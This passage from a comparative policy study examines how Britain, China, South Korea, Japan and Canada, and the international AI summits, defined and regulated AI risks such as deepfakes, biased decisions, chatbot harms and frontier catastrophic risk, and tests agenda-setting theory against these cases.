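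The timing of costs is a weaker explanation for the two retreats. Both came shortly before companies would have had to start paying to comply. But Leicht's reasoning about early costs and late benefits implies that catastrophic-risk laws should be the most fragile. Colorado's act did have a related weakness, because employers knew what an impact assessment would cost them but few applicants would ever learn that one had helped them.

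In Colorado, the definition itself partly lost support. The governor had never fully accepted it, and the Trump administration treated the ban on algorithmic discrimination as harmful in itself. There is little sign of this in the EU. The 2026 agreement moved the dates but left hiring on the high-risk list, and the act still includes the duty to check training data for bias.

California and Colorado both gave up a duty to prevent harm and kept a duty to inform, though they addressed entirely different harms and regulated different numbers of firms. California's SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. It would have covered only a small number of companies, but Governor Newsom still vetoed it, and the state settled for disclosure. Colorado replaced its duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination with requirements for notices and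 explanations.

The main difference was when the bargaining took place. Newsom vetoed the bill he disliked, while Polis signed his and asked for changes. If Polis had vetoed the bill in 2024, Colorado would look like another state that weakened a bill before passing it, and there would have been no repeal. New York's RAISE Act falls in between, because the legislature rewrote it after the governor signed it. Present-harm laws may look more exposed to reversal than they are, because the strictest catastrophic-risk bills never got far enough for anyone to reverse them.

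California's legislators cut developers' duties but kept catastrophic risks in the law, so a large developer must still assess those risks and publish how it does so. Colorado's legislators cut the duty to look for discrimination along with the duty to prevent it. The EU code has a milder form of this difference, since it requires a full assessment for weapons but only consideration of discrimination. The cost of checking thousands of workplaces may explain the difference in Colorado, but it can't explain the one in the EU code. If Colorado had followed California's example, it would have dropped the duty of care, kept the yearly assessment for the largest employers and software vendors, and made them publish the results.

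## The same contest in Britain, China, South Korea, Japan and Canada

In Colorado, California and Brussels, well-organised lobbies could reach lawmakers at several stages, and groups that lost at one stage tried again at the next. Much of the theory of agenda-setting comes from places like these, so it may not apply elsewhere. In Britain, a government with a majority decides which bills pass, and in China, independent campaign groups can barely operate.

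### Britain: an institute and no frontier law

By 2022 the British government had decided to leave AI to existing regulators, who would oversee it "at point of use", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a policy history from the Centre for the Governance of AI. A medical regulator would oversee medical AI, for example, and nobody would regulate the underlying models. ChatGPT and the extinction warnings of spring 2023 changed the plan. In May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account mentioned "existential threats". By November he had hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and founded the AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models.

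*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes this change of approach to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. Cheung concludes that the power to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a distinct form of power. The timing supports her, since ministers changed course within months although no AI disaster had happened in Britain. But it's impossible to separate the effect of the framing from other motives by looking at one country. Sunak also wanted to attract AI companies, and hosting a summit was an easy way to look like a leader.

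The new definition of the problem did not lead to a statute. Sunak argued in October 2023 that governments should not rush to regulate something they did not yet understand. The catastrophic-risk framing gave ministers a reason to act, but it also gave them a reason to wait, because the obvious first remedy for a poorly understood future danger is research.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), a change the science department (DSIT, 2025) called a "reset". techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes a stronger focus on security risks, including those that affect national security. AISI lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse among its subjects. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the government had cut bias out of AISI's work. Loss of control remained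 a concern. Ten days after the renaming, a minister warned in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that risks might come "from the models themselves".

Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) interprets the change as alignment with the new Trump administration's priorities. That is plausible, because Britain and the United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement that week. But the institute had always studied weapons and cyberattacks, so the new name had less effect on its work than on which harms the government was willing to call AI risks.

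The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but did not introduce a bill, and legislated on sexual images instead. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, requires companies to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report and criminalises "nudification" tools, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the Act also makes it illegal to possess AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Ministers still have to write most of the new duties for chatbots, and will probably do so by amending the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

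Advocates of a British frontier AI law had their best chance yet in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and AI agents had attacked government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier model in Britain. A lawyer told Breese that this was an overstatement, because a developer who copies material without a licence mainly risks a civil lawsuit.

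A few days later, Narayan took a different approach. He announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to address "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The bill covers essential services, data centres and their suppliers. If an energy company relies on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical commentary, says the new clause would let ministers inspect developers anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the plans more mildly, saying the government would learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent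 repeats. Both accounts could be right, since the government plans to settle much of the detail in later regulations.

Like the annual US defence acts, the bill could carry AI rules that ministers described as security measures, and campaigners tried to use it too. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, reproduced by the campaign group ControlAI in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, that would give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them during an emergency. The bill was still not law at the end of November, and the Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

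*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, found ten gaps in British AI policy. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and risk thresholds are acceptable. The report also found that nobody has the legal power to examine a model before release or to stop it. The institute relies on companies' cooperation and can't make a company act when they disagree about safety.

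On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier law because companies might respond by withholding their newest models from Britain, though he did not deny the danger (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that the institute would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. They had reason to worry, because the Trump administration had earlier blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models. But Smith cites research on commercial releases which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of models in Britain, compared with 11 percent in the EU. If those figures are right, even the EU's much heavier regulation has led developers to delay or withhold relatively few models.

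### China: control of content first

Chinese regulators were among the first to write binding rules for particular kinds of AI, and they started from a definition of harm that neither American camp shares. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, traced the rules on recommendation algorithms to 2017, when the Communist Party's newspaper attacked Toutiao, a popular app whose software chose each reader's news. The party was losing control over what people read, and it blamed the algorithm.

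The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the work on rules for recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. Companies must register algorithms that can influence public opinion with the regulator, and users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations. The rules also protect delivery workers from algorithms that set impossible schedules. Sheehan links this provision to a 2020 magazine investigation of riders who ran red lights to meet their apps' deadlines. Reporting on identifiable victims thus shaped a Chinese regulation, as it might have shaped an American bill.

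Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. A company must label realistic fakes and tell users to get a person's consent before altering that person's face or voice. In August 2023 the regulator added interim measures on generative AI, which require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent discrimination. An April draft had required training data and output to be accurate. After criticism from companies and scholars, the final version required providers only to take steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems that the public can't use. Bargaining therefore happened in China too, most of it inside the state and out of view. Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

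People have some protection from present harms outside these AI rules. Under China's 2021 privacy law, a person can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their interests and can refuse a decision made only by software. In December 2025 the internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. The draft would require companies to show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over if a user talks about suicide. California's chatbot law requires a similar reminder, but it passed after a bereaved parent's public campaign, and the Chinese draft was written without one.

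Frontier risks have appeared in official Chinese documents since at least 2024, when the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. A national framework published that September and revised a year later discusses loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons, but it is guidance and not law. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is binding. Its article on AI commits the state to improving risk monitoring but gives developers no specific duty to test for these dangers.

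The difference is clearest in the technical standard companies use to prepare for the Chinese government's pre-launch review. It names 31 safety risks, most of them about banned content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights. Providers need at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse. The standard also advises caution about models that can deceive people or copy themselves, but sets no comparable test for them. Some answers about weapons would presumably fail as illegal content. At the start of 2026, however, China had no published binding rule like California's, which sets a computing threshold and requires companies to plan for catastrophe. China's legislature had also dropped a general AI law from its yearly plan.

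### South Korea: both definitions in one statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's act, it regulates sensitive uses and very large models, but it is much shorter and has far lower penalties.

Members of South Korea's National Assembly had been introducing AI bills since 2020. A 2023 committee version strongly favoured industry and included the principle "allow first, regulate later". The National Human Rights Commission and civic groups objected, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The next Assembly merged 19 bills and passed the result on 26 December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching the president for declaring martial law. Despite the political crisis, both main parties wanted an AI law, and much of the drafting was already done.

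No AI catastrophe or mass movement preceded the act. South Korea did see the classic sequence of event, victim and law that year, but for a different harm. In August 2024, journalists exposed Telegram groups sharing fake sexual images of schoolgirls and other women. Within about a month, the Assembly made it a crime even to possess or watch such images.

The Basic Act contains three main sets of duties:

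- Providers must tell users when they are dealing with high-impact or generative AI, and must label AI-generated content.
- For "high-impact" AI in listed areas, such as hiring, loans, health care and energy, they must manage risks, explain results where technically possible and arrange human oversight.
- Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet further criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system to respond to incidents.

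In January the science ministry said that no existing model met all the criteria for the third set. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Amazon's cloud business, which sells AI services and stands to benefit from light enforcement, praised this emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*).

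So far the labelling duty has occupied companies most. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that 212 of the 461 online enquiries to the government's help desk by September concerned transparency. Companies were also unsure which systems count as high-impact. Campaign groups had complained that an employer or hospital that only uses someone else's AI may count as a "user", with no duties to the people it judges. In November a lawyer at a Seoul seminar said that the act leaves unclear who owes which duties and offers too little redress when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026).

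The dispute over definitions continued after the act passed. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes nine bills to amend the act, which legislators introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, from the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and supervise models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors considered the existing rules on dangerous models inadequate, despite the computing threshold. A member of the small Progressive Party wanted the high-impact list to include AI that assigns work and manages staff. Other bills would set limits for AI agents, protect children or loosen the labelling rules. In early August all nine were still at an early stage.

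Changes that promoted AI passed more easily. Amendments that took effect on 21 July direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and provide support for people who might be left behind by AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

### Japan: a proposal that shrank

Japan chaired the G7, a group of rich democracies, in 2023 and used the position to start the Hiroshima AI Process. This led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which includes assessing dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

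In February 2024 a working group in Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a binding law. The government would have designated the developers of the largest models and required them to test the models and report to the state, with penalties for failing to comply. The proposal should have had good prospects under Kingdon's theory, because it had sponsors in the ruling party, addressed a problem the government had itself raised at the G7, and came after a year of intense attention to AI.

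Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, contains none of those duties. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan for AI. Businesses must "endeavour" to cooperate with government policy. If a use of AI violates people's rights, officials can investigate and advise the company, but the act has no fines. Japan also has voluntary guidelines for business and its own AI safety institute, which cannot order companies to do anything.

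In Japan, the prevailing definition of AI risk was that the country was using too little AI. In a government survey, only about 9 percent of Japanese respondents had used generative AI in the 2023 financial year, compared with 56 percent in China. Ministers could point to existing laws for most harms. When X users began making sexualised images with Grok at the start of 2026, Japanese officials asked the company to improve its safeguards, whereas British and EU legislators wrote new bans.

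### Canada: from high-impact systems to chatbots

Canada introduced its AI bill in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger privacy bill, would have required the people responsible for "high-impact systems" to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output. But it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. In late 2023 the government proposed a list of high-impact systems that included hiring software, and it also proposed duties for general-purpose models.

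By then the bill had critics on both sides. Civil-liberties groups objected that the ministry had consulted too few people outside industry, and that a department responsible for promoting AI would also police it. Companies thought the duties were vague and too broad. These objections slowed the bill, and a committee was still working on it in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, facing an unrelated political crisis, announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. The suspension ended the bill.

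No federal law of similar scope has replaced it. The next government appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who promised to put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. In a July 2026 interview in *Q&A* (Nichols, 2026), he was still arguing that Canadians should adopt AI.

A shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 put chatbots on the political agenda. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier but had not told the police. On 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis procedures for self-harm, suicide and violence (Global News, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*). The bill probably covers violence because of the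 shooting, since American chatbot laws focus more on suicide.

Safety advocates Ridder interviewed welcomed the bill but thought much would depend on the details, and one wanted stronger action against chatbots that flatter their users. The same package included a new AI strategy, a privacy bill and a ban on social media for children under 16 (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). In September, Solomon promised a digital regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). The government was writing law for chatbots but leaving catastrophic risks to diplomacy. When asked about AI safety in the broader sense a week after promising the regulator, Solomon said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*).

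Canada's current rules on biased decisions are mostly narrow or provincial. A federal directive requires government departments to assess their own automated systems. Quebec gives people notice of fully automated decisions and a chance to put their case to a human. Since January 2026, larger employers in Ontario have had to disclose in job advertisements that they use AI to screen applicants. For frontier risks, Canada has a voluntary code from 2023 and a safety institute.

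### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments also tried to agree on a definition internationally. The four main summits each started from a different one.

| Summit | Official theme | Main concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
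| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Severe risks, alongside access and growth | Voluntary commitments from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | Action | Access, sustainability and jobs | Statement that Britain and the United States refused to sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | Development and a wider share of the benefits | Declaration by more than 80 countries and organisations, and voluntary company commitments |

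The host of each AI summit chose its theme. Britain wanted to discuss frontier models, France wanted investment and a European alternative to American companies, and India wanted poorer countries to benefit from AI. A proposal for binding rules would have needed continued support as the themes changed. At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

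The summits would probably not have led to a treaty even if their theme had stayed the same. They had no power to make law and no permanent body to draft a text between meetings. They worked by consensus, so any government could weaken the wording or stay away. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, had the most to lose from binding rules.

A committee at the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states and long experience of writing treaties, spent about two years on a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Britain, the United States and the EU signed it in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it lets each government decide how to apply the principles to private companies. Still, many of the governments that accepted this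 treaty had produced only declarations in another venue. The treaty covers rights rather than catastrophe, so either the venue or the definition of risk could explain the difference.

The summits influenced law indirectly. In Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California and the EU later made such documents compulsory for large developers, which was easier because most of them had already written one. The summit in Britain also led other governments to set up testing institutes, which formed an international network in 2024. The British committee now wants a global convention on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

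### Where the theory predicts badly

The table compares binding rules except where noted. The Chinese and Japanese entries show national rules in force at the start of 2026, and the others show the position later that year.

| Harm | Britain | China | South Korea | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Crime, and removal within 48 hours | Banned content, and consent to alter a face | Crime, including viewing | General criminal law | Right to sue in some provinces |
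| Biased decisions | General equality and data law | Right to an explanation, ban on discriminatory output | Duties for high-impact uses | General law and voluntary guidance | Notice and human review in Quebec |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Specific duties still to come | General content rules, specific draft | Disclosure that it is AI | Voluntary guidance | Bill C-34, not yet law |
| Unlabelled AI content | No general duty | Mandatory labels | Mandatory labels | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary code |
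| Weapons and loss of control | Voluntary testing, cyber bill pending | Frameworks, few specific duties | Duties above a computing threshold | Voluntary code | Voluntary code |

Canada fits the theory best. After a shooting drew attention to a harm, ministers had a bill within four months, and its wording matches the event. Legislation on sexual deepfakes in Britain and South Korea also fits the theory, as legislators there could extend familiar offences.

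Britain is the hardest case for the theory. Its government adopted the catastrophic-risk framing earlier and more fully than any other, and the country had an expert institute, an active safety campaign and a run of alarming incidents. The government also had a majority in the House of Commons, so ministers did not need to bargain with an opposition party. Under the theory, Britain should have passed a frontier law before Illinois did. The definition decided what the government studied and spent money on, but dependence on foreign companies better explains why Britain has no such law. California can regulate frontier developers because many of them are based there and would find it hard to leave. British ministers fear that regulated companies would sell their newest models elsewhere. This is a limit on power, one of the rival explanations, though it comes from the market rather than a constitution.

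South Korea is a problem for the opposite reason. It has a duty on catastrophic risk but had neither a strong safety movement nor a disaster. Borrowing from abroad explains the act better than any domestic contest does. The high-impact list resembles the EU's, and the figure of 10²⁶ operations had appeared in American policy before the Korean ministry adopted it. Borrowing may also explain why the duty is so light. No Korean group had fought for it, and the ministry set its criteria so high that no model qualified at first. A theory about competition between definitions explains little about a country that takes both definitions from abroad.

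In Japan, the governing party and the ministries decided the outcome, and outside groups had few chances to move the issue to a friendlier venue. The decision fits the theory as a victory for the innovation frame, but the opposite decision would have fit just as easily, so the theory is a poor guide to what such a government will do next.

In China, news stories about victims can change the rules, as they did in the delivery riders' case, and ministries bargain over drafts. But the internet regulator's job is to control information, and that predicts the content of its early AI rules better than public attention does. Researchers also can't see most of the proposals that Chinese officials reject, so suppression is even harder to tell from indifference than in the United States, where researchers can at least interview people whose proposals failed. The lack of a frontier law like California's,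 for example, could mean that Chinese leaders consider the danger remote, want to protect their companies, or supervise the leading laboratories through unpublished instructions.
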